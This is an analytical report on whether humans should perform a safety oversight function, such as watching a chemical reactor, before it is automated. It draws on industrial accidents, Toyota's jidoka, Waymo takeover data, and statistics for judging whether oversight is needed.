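# Should people perform a safety oversight function before it is automated?

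## What does it mean to automate an oversight function, and in what order can it be done?

An oversight function is the work of watching a hazardous process, noticing when it is becoming dangerous, and stepping in. Chemical plants, aircraft and hospitals all depend on it. Automating the function means giving some or all of that work to a machine. Designers can do this after people have done the work for years or before anyone has done it. The question is whether people should do the work first, so that experience can show whether the process needs watching.

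This question has no established literature of its own. Parts of it appear in function allocation (the design step that assigns each function to people, machines or both), functional safety (the branch of engineering concerned with how dependable protective equipment has to be) and human factors research on how people work with machines. Recent work on human oversight of AI addresses some of the same problems in different terms.

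Consider a plant that makes a chemical in batches in one large vessel. The reaction gives off heat, which cold water in a jacket around the vessel carries away. A controller adjusts the water flow to hold the temperature at its set point, and an operator watches the readings from a control room. If the cooling fails, she has to notice and respond, for example by opening an emergency water supply, dumping the batch, or getting everyone out. The owner is now considering a device that would watch the readings in her place.

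She would not have long, because heat leaves the vessel at a rate that rises linearly with temperature, while the reaction produces heat at a rate that rises exponentially. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, takes this account from *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet that Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for small and medium-sized chemical firms. Once heat production overtakes removal, the gap widens, and cooling that would have been ample early on makes little difference later.

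An accident at T2 Laboratories in Jacksonville, Florida, in December 2007 seems to have followed this course. The company was making its 175th batch of a gasoline additive when, at 1:23 pm, the process operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem. One owner joined the operator in the control room. At 1:33 the reactor burst, and the explosion killed both of them and two other workers. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US federal board that investigates chemical accidents (CSB), names a loss of cooling as the likely cause of the runaway reaction.

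### Control, oversight and a disagreement about words

Two kinds of work go on in a control room like that one. Regulating the temperature is a control function, which means work that keeps a process on its intended course. At T2, a computer program did much of this work. Once the operator had started the cooling, the program injected water into the jacket at intervals, according to how fast the temperature was rising. An oversight function is the work of watching a process or its controller, judging whether it is becoming unsafe, and intervening or calling for intervention. Watching for signs that the temperature regulation has failed, and acting on them, is an oversight function. The same person may do both kinds of work, but a plant can automate all of its temperature control and still leave the oversight to a person.

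Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "oversight" more narrowly, for review after the fact and for policy and governance. They define control as operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent a failure. By these definitions, an operator who opens the emergency water exercises control, and a manager who goes through last month's batch records exercises oversight. But they also recognise "active oversight", in which a person monitors a system in real time and triggers a control when something looks wrong, which fairly describes the operator's job. In their example of an automated production line with human quality control, the inspectors oversee the system if its boundary is drawn around the machines alone, but are a component of it if the boundary includes them. They treat the choice of boundary as a management decision.

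By contrast, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as people monitoring an AI system and intervening when the risk calls for it, which includes halting or overriding a single output before harm occurs. It separates a task layer, where the work gets done, from an oversight layer that watches it. This report also counts intervention before harm as oversight and keeps the two layers, but it doesn't restrict oversight to humans, because then oversight couldn't be automated even in principle. The reactor and its temperature controller still belong to the task layer, and whoever or whatever watches them belongs to the oversight layer. Readers who prefer Manheim and Homewood's vocabulary can substitute "real-time protective control" without changing the question of order.

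### The parts of the job

The operator's watch has four parts. She observes the temperature, pressure and water flow, assesses what the readings mean (for instance, that the cooling has stopped and a runaway may follow), decides what to do, and intervenes. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave a widely used version of this division, calling the parts information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. In their model, a designer can automate each part to a different degree. A high-temperature alarm takes over some of the observing and a crude part of the assessing. A motorised dump valve worked by a button automates only the intervening. The owner therefore needs to say which parts he means before asking whether to automate the watch.

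CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) covers two accidents at a caramel-colouring factory in Louisville, Kentucky, in which different parts of this chain failed. In April 2003, operators were heating a vessel that had no control system or alarms. They had to read gauges on the spot, had other work to do, and didn't notice when the temperature passed its target. The vessel had no relief device and its vent was probably shut. It exploded and killed a worker. The failure was in observing, and a simple alarm might have made up for it.

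In November 2024, both the controller and the operators observed the problem. A vent valve on another reactor closed at about 2:39 pm and stuck, and the pressure began to climb above its set point. The controller signalled the vent to open, and later shut off the steam and turned on the cooling water, as its programmers intended. The operators saw the readings go wrong before the reactor's image on their screen turned red at 2:52. But nobody at the plant knew that the sugar in the recipe could decompose fast enough to overwhelm both the cooling and the relief valve. The site's procedures required people to evacuate once the reactor passed its safe operating limits, but no alarm marked those limits, and because of poor training the operators did not fully understand what passing them meant. They stayed to find the fault, and at 2:57 the reactor exploded, killing two people.

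Better sensors would have helped little that afternoon. An alarm at the safe limit might have helped, because whoever sets the limit does the assessing, and part of the deciding, in advance. But it would still have given little protection to people who had not learned to leave when it sounded.

Deciding can be divided further, according to whether the machine needs a person's approval or the person has only a veto. Parasuraman and colleagues place these at adjacent levels on a scale of increasing machine authority. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects within a set time. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the two differ in kind. A person whose approval the system needs is a "gate", without whom nothing happens, while a person with a veto is a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs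 without her. Suppose the owner's device detects a cooling failure and proposes to dump the batch while the operator is down the corridor. If the device needs her approval, the batch stays in the reactor until she responds. If she has only a veto and doesn't object in time, the device dumps the batch, which wastes good product when the alarm is false.

The parts also affect one another. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An operator with a dependable alarm, for example, has less reason to watch the gauge. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the human factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that models built on human information processing may describe operators in complex systems badly and make predictions that do not match what happens in practice. The four stages are still useful for naming the parts of a job, but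 this is a reason for caution about using them to predict how well a person will do the parts that remain.

### The possible orders

Under the human-first order, the operator would watch the reactor for a period while the owner recorded every cooling failure and how she responded. He would then judge from the record whether the reactor needs watching, and would buy the device only if it does. Some definitions of automation already assume that a person performed the function first. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of human factors guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, defines automation as a machine's independent performance of a function "formerly carried out by a human". Taken literally, this definition means that the owner could not automate watching the reactor unless a person had done it before.

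The middle step, judging what the period of human performance has shown, is easy to leave out. T2's operators had made 174 batches before the fatal one. The reaction ran away in Batch 5, and in Batch 10 the temperature again rose further than anyone expected. The company adjusted its recipe and procedures between these early batches, and after Batch 11 one of the owners wrote to the investors to declare a successful start-up. From Batch 42 the company made batches a third larger, so its early experience was of a somewhat different process. By the day of the accident, the operating procedures no longer included the emergency instructions for loss of cooling found in earlier versions. The CSB concluded that the company had failed to recognise the runaway hazard despite a number of near-misses.

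Under the machine-first order, the device is in place before the first batch. T2's reactor had a primitive safeguard of this kind, a rupture disc, which bursts at a set pressure and lets the contents out. The disc does all four parts of the job, and no operator has to do the job first. People still choose the bursting pressure and the size of the pipe, a kind of influence Baum and Laux call anticipatory. Their example is a vehicle's emergency braking, which acts too quickly for a person to correct but whose trigger distance a person may be able to set beforehand. People can also make these choices badly. T2's relief system could not cope with the pressure of a runaway reaction, and the one at Louisville in 2024 would have had to be four times larger to prevent the rupture.

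In parallel running, the operator keeps her authority while the device only logs when it would have dumped the batch. The owner then compares that log with what she did. He can make parallel running the last stage of a human-first order, or he can start it on the first day, before he has decided whether the plant needs watching.

He can also drop the function by changing the process so that there is nothing to watch for. Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer, described inherently safer design as "the avoidance of hazards rather than their control by added-on protective equipment". An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) quotes him and describes a plant in Lodi, New Jersey, where an explosion killed five employees in 1995. The plant was blending a mixture known to be unstable in contact with water, and it used water for cooling and on a mechanical seal. A company could monitor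 the water carefully in such a plant, or it could cool with something else. For the reactor, the equivalent might be to feed the ingredients in slowly, so that there is never much unreacted material present that could run away.

Dropping a function on those grounds is different from never giving it to anyone. JRC's *Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a dye reactor with no temperature or pressure alarms and no automatic shutdown. Its operators had no training for a runaway reaction, and its chart recorder only went up to 150 °C, although the dye began to decompose at 195 °C. The hazard remained, and neither people nor machines had a workable way to guard against it.

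An owner can also choose a different order for each part. At T2, instruments supplied the temperature and pressure readings, and it would be odd to insist that people first try to judge the heat of a sealed steel vessel without them. The dispute over whether people should go first is therefore mostly about assessing and deciding.

### Three claims about the watch

Suppose the operator has watched the reactor for years without an accident, and the owner concludes that he should replace her with a device that does the job as well. He is treating three claims as one: that the function is necessary, that people perform it adequately, and that a machine performs it at least as well as they do. The function is necessary if, given all the other safeguards, the risk would be unacceptably high without it. Each claim can be true of the reactor while the other two are false.

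Monitoring can be necessary even when both the operator and the automatic device do it badly. Suppose a vessel's relief valve is too small for a runaway reaction, so that only a timely response to a cooling failure prevents a rupture. The operator has other duties and, like the Louisville operators in 2003, misses things. The device is worse because it reads the controller's command to the water valve, not the valve's actual position. If the valve is commanded to open but sticks shut, the device registers it as open. Real plants have such gaps. In 2024, the Louisville plant collected no data on the actual position of its vent valve, and investigators had to infer it from surveillance footage and readings on other equipment.

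People can also be good at a watch that the plant does not need. An attentive operator might catch every cooling failure in a reactor whose relief system is large enough to vent the worst runaway safely. The plant would have been acceptably safe without her. If the device misses half of what she catches, the claim about the machine is false too. This case is awkward for the human-first order because her watch looks just like a necessary one from the control room. In both, the cooling fails now and then, the operator responds, and nothing explodes.

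Finally, a device can do a job "at least as well" as a person even when the person does it badly and the plant does not need it done. Suppose the reactor still has its large relief system, the operator misses half of the cooling failures, and the device misses no more than she does. Running the two in parallel would give a favourable result, and the owner might well buy the device because of it. The device would add little to the protection the relief system already provides, and it would sometimes dump a good batch.

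## Why have people perform the function first?

The clearest published case for having people go first comes from the carmaker Toyota. It uses the word jidoka, loosely translated as "automation with a human touch", for machines that stop themselves when something goes wrong. In its account of its production system, Toyota prescribes that workers first do the job by hand until they can do it smoothly and correctly, then remove waste and inconsistency until anyone could do it. Only then do they work out how to detect abnormalities and build the detection into a machine. Toyota explicitly rejects "starting with a machine from the beginning".

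Toyota wants machines to check for faults as well as do the work. If a machine detects a fault and stops, nobody has to stand beside it. A display board called an andon lights up, and a worker comes to see what is wrong. Where people do the work, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which also lights the board. Both are oversight functions, which Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls "mechanical jidoka" and "human jidoka".

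### The loom, and the return to manual work

Toyota traces the idea to a loom. A loom passes one thread, the weft, through a set of stretched threads, the warp. If any thread breaks and the loom keeps running, it produces damaged cloth. Many workers once did little except watch for broken warp threads, according to AllAboutLean's *The Toyoda Model G Loom (with Videos)*.

In 1897 Sakichi Toyoda, who founded the Toyota group, completed a power loom that stopped when the weft broke or ran out. The model his firm released in 1905 also stopped when a warp thread broke. According to Toyota's *Section 1. The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda*, one operator could then run several looms because none needed constant watching. On the later Type G loom, the tension of each warp thread holds up a small piece of sheet metal. When the thread breaks, the metal drops and the loom stops.

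The loom loosely fits the human-first order, because people did the watching before the machine did. But a mill owner did not need a trial to learn whether the watching mattered, because he could see the damage in the cloth. The fault the workers watched for was also simple enough for a strip of metal to detect.

Over the following century, Toyota automated so much that it began to put people back into jobs it had automated. The Japan Times' *Gods edging out robots at Toyota facility* (2014) describes workers in a corner of Honsha, the company's oldest plant, hammering glowing metal into crankshafts, a job machines had been doing. According to the same Bloomberg report, as carried by the NZ Herald, Toyota had introduced about 100 such manual workspaces in its Japanese factories within three years.

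Mitsuru Kawai, the veteran who led this effort, had learned his trade by hand, while the younger people in his plant knew only automation. He had also worried that the company was growing too fast in the years before it recalled more than 10 million vehicles. He told Bloomberg that "there's no machine that is eternally stable," and he wanted people who could monitor the machines.

Toyota still used robots in 96 per cent of the production process at another of its plants. According to Toyota UK's *TNGA explained*, Kawai estimated that one manual line was 50 per cent less efficient than a fully automated one, but kept it because he thought it vital for training engineers. He also claimed gains, and Bloomberg reported that the crankshaft line was 96 per cent shorter than three years earlier and that material waste had fallen by about 10 per cent. Jeffrey Liker, a professor of industrial engineering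 who visited Honsha, gives a similar account in Gray's *Applying the Toyota Production System (TPS) to Automated Manufacturing Processes*. He says Kawai stopped some of the automation and gave the work to highly skilled people, whose ideas went into the rebuilt machines, and that the lines became half as complex.

These figures come from the company or from a sympathetic visitor, and neither Liker nor Bloomberg compares the lines with similar ones that stayed automated. The figures are also about making crankshafts, where a worker who forges metal by hand performs the control function and learns to spot faults by doing so. The operator of the reactor in the earlier example would only watch while a controller held the temperature. Toyota also assumes that somebody has to catch faults, so its account has no step for asking whether the watching is needed. Toyota's practice of starting with manual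 work is a good source of reasons for people to go first, but each reason has to be justified again for a process that can explode.

### Learning what "abnormal" means

A device that monitors a reactor needs a rule for when to act. Suppose the temperature in every batch overshoots its set point by a few degrees after the second ingredient is added, then settles. An engineer working only from the design documents might put the trip point just above the set point, and the device would dump good batches every week. An operator who has run fifty batches knows that the overshoot is harmless, and she may also know that a slow drift to the same temperature an hour later is not. If she monitors the reactor before the rule is written, the engineer can include both facts in it.

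In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave a reason to think such knowledge is hard to get any other way. Operators who find out for themselves how to control a plant form beliefs about how the process can behave, and they use these to work out what to try. She held that this kind of knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. But she also noted that people controlling a plant by hand notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, and may be poor at noticing changes in the others. So an operator who only watches probably learns less than one who runs the reactor. An owner who has already automated the temperature control would get a weaker version of what Toyota gets from manual work.

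A more serious problem is that factory faults are frequent and do little damage, while disasters are rare. Liker reports that Kawai's plant once had 2,004 defects a year. Each one wasted some metal and gave the workers something to study. A reactor may run for years without a cooling failure, and the first one may destroy it. No number of uneventful batches would have shown the Louisville operators in 2024 how fast their sugar could decompose. Chemists can learn more about that danger by testing a small sample in a laboratory than operators can from years at the controls.

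So the argument holds for ordinary variation, and sometimes for early warnings like the two hot batches at T2. Performing the function first can help an engineer avoid unnecessary interventions, but it helps much less with recognizing a real runaway.

At Toyota, people also learned by studying automated machines. In weekly meetings, Kawai had his students draw, with pencil and paper, what was happening inside the machines and look for problems as they drew. Liker credits this exercise with cutting the defects he counted to almost zero within a year. If he is right, people can learn a lot about abnormalities by studying a machine that is already running. An owner who installed his device on the first day could give his staff the same exercise.

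### A baseline for the machine

Nobody can tell whether a device monitors as well as a person without first measuring the person's performance. While the operator has the job, the owner can record what share of the cooling failures she notices, how long she takes to respond, and how often she acts when nothing is wrong. Without these records, he can only compare the device with his impression of her work.

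The operator's performance may be too low a standard for judging the device. Bainbridge cites experiments which found that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. A device could easily outperform a tired operator in the sixth hour of a quiet shift and still be far too unreliable for the reactor.

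The baseline also depends on who is on shift. Bainbridge describes studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. These studies measured how well operators controlled a process, not how well they monitored it, but an owner who records one operator's performance should still expect another's to differ.

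He could set an absolute target instead. A software architect interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), who works on driver-assistance systems for cars, aims for no more than 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. That is one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running. A system could outperform every person it replaced and still miss such a target.

But the architect also said that his field lacks the tools and methods to make a proper case that its systems are trustworthy. When engineers can't demonstrate the absolute figure, comparing a device with people at least lets them reject one that is worse than what it replaces. This seems to me the right use for a human baseline, as a minimum that a device has to meet before anyone asks whether it is good enough.

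### Cases for building the machine

The records that provide a baseline can also help engineers build the device. Each time the operator intervenes, the log records the readings along with her judgement that they were dangerous. Engineers can use these labelled cases to tune an alarm or to train a program that classifies new readings as safe or dangerous.

Toyota does something similar with craft skills at its Teiho plant. It analyses its craftspeople's skills digitally, mainly to train their successors, and is looking into automating those skills later. *Monozukuri Supporting Toyota's Competitiveness* (Kawai, 2018) describes how engineers built a craftsman's way of moving into a paint-spraying robot, which then turned less at the ends of each pass.

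Another of Kawai's slides compares two teachers for a robot that writes calligraphy, one who has studied calligraphy and one who never has. Kawai concludes that a robot writes beautifully only if a skilled person teaches it. The example also shows a risk of using labelled cases, because engineers who copy a person's work also copy her bad habits. If the operator never looks at the vent pressure, her log will mark every rise in it as normal, and a program trained on that log will ignore the same rises. Even a complete log doesn't prove that she was paying attention, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

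The owner can limit this by having somebody else, who has the maintenance records and some knowledge of the chemistry, label the cases afterwards. A telecoms architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues similarly wants separate AI systems to produce code and the guardrails that check it, because otherwise "you test what you implemented and not what you should". Independent labelling cannot supply missing events, though. After several years the log may hold thousands of ordinary batches and no runaways, in which case the engineers will have to get their dangerous cases from experiments or simulation.

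### People who can judge the machine

Someone who has watched the reactor herself can better tell when the device is behaving oddly, and can better take over if it breaks. Bainbridge saw this in the automated plants of her day, where former manual operators did the monitoring. There was some concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. She thought classroom teaching was a poor substitute because people understand and remember little of what they never practise.

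She also argued that no operator can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because it works faster and takes more into account than a person can. The operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable, which requires a sense of what an acceptable decision looks like. Kawai made a similar complaint about automated factories, saying that somebody who just pushes buttons does not know what is happening inside the machine. He had become worried after seeing engineers at Toyota's plants in developing countries, where people still worked by hand. He feared that if the Japanese staff lost those skills, they could offer such plants only "verbal advice, like a pundit".

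However, workers lose the skill if they don't use it, and the plant loses it when they retire. Toyota based its automation on the skills of its own workers, but it still had to bring back manual lines for a later generation. Having people do the work first therefore gives a plant competent judges only for a while. To keep them, the plant needs to give its workers regular practice. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, time on a simulator.

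A plant that automated from the start could also use simulators, which weakens the case for any particular order. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, however. A period of real operation might reveal a few such faults, but the owner can't count on it.

### Dropping a function before anyone builds it

If the owner learns that the reactor does not need watching, he saves the cost of designing, testing and maintaining the device, and he doesn't lose the batches it would have dumped by mistake. This is the most direct argument for having people perform the function first, because it is the only one that depends on judging the need before automating.

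Tesla, the electric car company, is an example of what can happen otherwise. In 2018 it was far behind on production of its Model 3, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*). Part of the problem was a robot that placed fibreglass mats on top of the battery pack. It used a vision system to find the mats, but it often either failed to pick them up or put them in the wrong place, and it kept stopping the line.

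Musk then asked his team whether the mats were necessary. The mats were meant to reduce noise, so Tesla tested a car with and without them and found "no change in the noise in the cabin", according to Slate's *Elon Musk says a flufferbot caused the Model 3 delays* (2018). Tesla dropped both the mats and the robot. Musk's second example was a plate that sealed an unused port on the battery pack, which he said added cost and staff and also "added a failure mode". An unneeded safeguard can also add a failure mode to a reactor.

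Tesla didn't need people to place the mats first to find out whether they were useful. It found out by comparing cars with and without them, which it could have done before a person or a robot had placed any on the line. The robot's failures prompted Tesla to ask whether the mats were any use. Musk said that human hands are much better at the job, so if people had been doing it, the line would probably have run smoothly and perhaps nobody would have asked.

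The same could happen with the operator. She is already in the control room, so assigning her the watch costs little and needs no special justification, whereas a request to buy a device would make somebody ask what it was for. If nothing goes wrong, the owner has no obvious occasion to review her role. He also can't test whether she is needed as Tesla did, by removing her and seeing what happens, because the reactor might explode. A temporary watch can therefore become permanent without anyone having shown that it is needed. To prevent that, the owner would have to decide at the outset when he will review the watch and what evidence would lead him to end it.

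### What practitioners say

Some organisations set human oversight by general rule. The study by Bosch and colleagues includes a retail bank whose policy requires a person in the loop for every AI system. The bank's engineering lead acknowledged that this slows things down and called it a deliberate trade for lower risk. That may be sensible, but a rule that covers every system doesn't show which ones need a person.

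A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for the energy sector favoured a more gradual approach. He said that "humans need to always be in the loop at the start" and that he would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grows. Several other participants expected a similar progression, in which people first review a system's outputs before it acts, and later monitor it and step in only occasionally.

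The consultant's order resembles the human-first order, except that his people stay until they trust the vehicle. This period can produce evidence about how well the vehicle performs, but it does not show whether the oversight was necessary or what, if anything, should take over the watching once the people leave.

He recounts a project from his own experience in which engineers extended a vehicle's autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. In a later test, also in a controlled environment, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its kill switch. He blamed the engineers for bypassing the tests. His account supports releasing control in stages, but the safeguard in it was a fail-safe fitted to the vehicle before anyone had relieved the human of control.

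The study records practitioners' opinions and does not measure how organisations fared after having people perform a function first or automating it from the start. Three research teams interviewed eighteen senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields that included telecoms, defence, cars, aviation, banking, energy and government. They found participants through their professional networks, referrals from earlier participants, and direct approaches to organisations in fields not yet covered. The researchers did not design the sample to be statistically representative, and they note that it leans towards large organisations and technical staff. The consultant's view is therefore informed testimony from one person in one industry, and the study has no accident or error rates to check it against.

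## What would show that an oversight function is needed?

The operator's watch makes the reactor safer only when she makes an additional catch, meaning she stops an accident that nothing else would have stopped. Let d be the number of demands per year, meaning occasions when the process becomes dangerous and a safeguard has to act. Let q be the share of demands that other safeguards, such as the relief valve, would stop without her, and let p be the share of the rest that she catches. She then makes d(1 − q)p additional catches per year.

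Suppose the cooling fails dangerously once every two years (d = 0.5) and the other safeguards would deal with nine failures in ten (q = 0.9). (All the figures for the reactor are illustrative.) If nobody were watching, 0.05 demands per year, or one every 20 years, would end in an explosion. An operator who catches 80 per cent of these makes 0.04 additional catches per year, or one every 25 years.

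Whether the function is necessary depends on d(1 − q) and on how much harm an explosion would do. It doesn't depend on p, because how well the operator watches the reactor doesn't change how dangerous it is. But if the owner runs a trial and counts catches, the count does depend on p. With an overloaded operator who catches only 10 per cent, the owner should expect one additional catch in 200 years instead of one in 25, and might conclude that the reactor hardly needs watching. The worse people are at the job, the more a human trial can understate the need for the function.

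### How long the trial would have to be

If additional catches happen independently at a constant average rate r, the number in T years follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−rT). The owner has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one when e^(−rT) = 0.05, which gives T = ln(20)/r, or about 3/r. At 0.04 catches per year, he needs about 75 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. At 0.005 per year, the rate with the overloaded operator, he needs about 600.

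Nobody would run the 600-year trial to its end, because the operator would fail to prevent about 27 explosions. Explosions also show that oversight is needed, so the owner can count them along with catches. Together they happen at the rate d(1 − q), whatever p is, which gives the owner a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one within 60 reactor-years. The first such event is an explosion one time in five with the good operator and nine times in ten with the overloaded one, so an owner with an overloaded operator usually learns from an explosion that the reactor needed watching.

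Most trials would end long before a catch or an explosion happens. In a trial of five reactor-years, the chance of seeing neither is 78 per cent.

### What a quiet record rules out

The same arithmetic in reverse gives the "rule of three". If the owner has seen no events in T years, any rate above 3/T would have produced that result less than 5 per cent of the time, so 3/T is an upper 95 per cent limit on the rate. For a series of n separate trials, such as batches or operations, the limit is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients, because some surgeons were claiming operations with no deaths or even no complications.

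T2 Laboratories had made 174 batches without an explosion when it started the fatal one. By the rule of three, that record was compatible with a risk as high as one explosion in 58 batches. Some statisticians use a stricter convention. *Single event*, a teaching note, sets the limit at the rate that would give a clean record a 2.5 per cent chance instead of 5. The limit is then about 3.7 divided by the number of batches, or one in 47 for T2.

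For the reactor, ten quiet years give an upper limit of 0.3 additional catches per year. The true rate of 0.04 and a rate of zero are both far below that limit, so the record is consistent with either. The owner can rule out an additional catch every year or two, but he probably never expected that many. He would need 75 quiet years to bring the limit down to 0.04.

Even these figures assume that events are independent and that the process stays the same, but T2 changed both its recipe and its batch size. Events can also come in bunches, for example when a worn pump fails several times before anyone replaces it. If additional catches came in bunches of four, the bunches would arrive a quarter as often as single catches would, and the owner would need about 300 reactor-years instead of 75 for the same chance of seeing any.

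Some evidence suggests that AI coding agents, programs that write and edit software over many steps, make mistakes in bunches. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, fitted statistical models to recorded sessions from five software projects and tested them on 78 other sessions, which contained 52 errors. Models that used recent errors predicted later errors better than models that did not. The analysis is exploratory and its labels are provisional, but it is a reason to check for bunching before using 3/T on such a system.

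### What the watch is worth

An additional catch prevents a loss, L. Against that, the owner has to set the cost of running the watch and the cost of false interventions, which are alarms, stops or takeovers when there was no danger. The net value of the watch per year is

d(1 − q)pL − (false interventions per year × cost of each) − running cost.

Suppose an explosion costs $20 million and dumping a batch unnecessarily costs $200,000. Human monitoring costs $1 million a year, mostly in wages, while machine monitoring costs $100,000 but catches fewer problems.

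| Watch | p | Losses prevented per year | False interventions per year | Their cost | Running cost | Net value per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 0.8 | $0.8 million | 0.5 | $0.1 million | $1 million | −$0.3 million |
| Machine | 0.6 | $0.6 million | 1 | $0.2 million | $0.1 million | +$0.3 million |
| Machine with more false alarms | 0.6 | $0.6 million | 4 | $0.8 million | $0.1 million | −$0.3 million |

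The operator does the job better than either machine but still loses money. An owner who tried a human operator first, and judged the watch by whether it paid for itself, would end it and never buy the machine in the second row, which would have gained him $0.3 million a year. So a human trial that loses money doesn't show that a machine would lose money too.

A successful human trial doesn't show whether automation would be worthwhile either. If the operator is in the control room anyway and the watch adds only $200,000 to the wage bill, the human watch gains $0.5 million a year. The owner might then confidently automate it and end up with the machine in the third row. That machine breaks even at two and a half false interventions a year, and he can't learn from the human trial whether it will make more or fewer.

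The value of either watch also depends on the other safeguards in place, because adding or removing one changes q. Suppose the owner keeps the operator and also installs the machine. If their misses are unrelated, the machine adds only the catches that she would have missed, or 0.006 a year. These are worth $120,000 a year, which doesn't cover the machine's costs even at one false intervention a year, so the machine is worth installing in place of the operator but not in addition to her.

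Net value also doesn't determine whether the function is necessary. The human watch breaks even at an L of $27.5 million, and a company that counts only its own plant and lost sales will choose a lower L than one that also counts the people in the building. Most people would not accept an explosion that killed workers every 20 years, even if preventing it lost money. In that case the function is necessary, and the calculation only helps the owner choose the cheapest adequate way to provide it.

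If the trial has produced no catches, the owner still has to decide what rate to put into the formula. Ten quiet years are consistent with a rate of zero, at which the human watch loses $1.1 million a year, and with the upper limit of 0.3 catches a year, at which it gains $4.9 million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper 95 per cent limits chosen to be conservative can backfire when used in further decisions, and conclude that "it is better to be candid than conservative". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people multiply several such limits, and that comparisons become incoherent when they use the limit for one option and another method for its rival. An owner who compared the operator's upper limit with the machine's measured catch rate would make that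 second mistake.

The owner can instead state his assumptions openly with a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a probability distribution for what he believed before the trial, called a prior, and updates it with what he sees. Suppose his knowledge of similar plants is equivalent to a record of about one additional catch in 25 reactor-years. With one common choice of prior, he adds his own ten years without a catch to that record, which gives one catch in 35 years. The operator's catches are then worth about $570,000 a year. If his prior were instead equivalent to one catch in five years, the same trial would give one in 15, and the catches would be worth about $1.3 million a year. He would end the watch with the first prior and keep it with the second.

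That sensitivity is the main objection to the method. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), on autonomous vehicles, argues that a prior may do no harm when there are plenty of data, but that with few or no failures the conclusions depend heavily on it and may be dangerously unsound. After 75 quiet years the two owners would nearly agree, at one catch in 100 years and one in 80. Ten years in, their disagreement is about what they knew beforehand, and more months of watching will do little to settle it, so they would do better to look for other kinds of evidence.

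### Where the figures can come from

The owner can estimate d, q and p separately and multiply them, without waiting for an additional catch. Each estimate can come from the best source for it.

A live trial is good at measuring things that happen often. In a few years the owner can learn what the watch costs, how many batches it wastes, and roughly how often the cooling fails. But he can easily overestimate the need for the operator if he doesn't work out what would have happened without her. If she acts on 80 per cent of all cooling failures before the other safeguards can, she will log an average of 0.4 successful interventions a year, but the relief valve would have handled nine in ten of those failures. An owner who credits her with preventing an explosion every two and a half years overstates the need tenfold. A live trial can also understate the need if she is inattentive and catches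 too few failures.

Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, has worked this out from recorded data. In 2019 its cars drove 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained operator in the driver's seat who watched the road while the software drove and could take over at any time. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, used the recording of each takeover to simulate what the car would have done in the next few seconds if the operator had not intervened. There were more than 27,000 takeovers, only a tiny fraction of them related to safety, and in 27 the car would have hit something or been hit. Those 27 are additional catches, about one for every 226,000 miles.

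Schwall and colleagues also list the contacts that the operators did not prevent, which allows a rough estimate of p. Nineteen happened with an operator on board, so the operators prevented 27 out of 46, or 59 per cent. This probably understates their performance, because in eight of the 19 another vehicle ran into the back of a car that had stopped. Severity matters as much as the count. None of the contacts, real or simulated, would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, although five of the simulated ones would have set off an airbag. By the rule of three, having no severe contacts in 6.1 million miles is still compatible with a rate of about one every two million miles.

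This method's weakness is that the analyst has to guess how other road users would have behaved. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and takes over to keep up speed. If the analyst replays the scene with the car slowing and the vehicle behind moving as it really did, the two collide. But in the real event, the driver behind had no reason to brake. Schwall and colleagues therefore replaced the recorded motion in such cases with a model of how people avoid collisions. The model gives one response to each situation, whereas real drivers vary, and it belongs to the company whose cars it is used to judge. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations as "informative, but not definitive".

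The reactor's owner could do the same with each of the operator's interventions, using the readings up to the moment she acted to calculate whether the relief valve would have been enough without her. He could also go through the batches in which she did nothing, to find the cooling failures she missed. Both checks work only if the instruments recorded the relevant data. Nobody recorded the position of the Louisville vent valve, so a reviewer would have had little evidence of whether it had stuck before.

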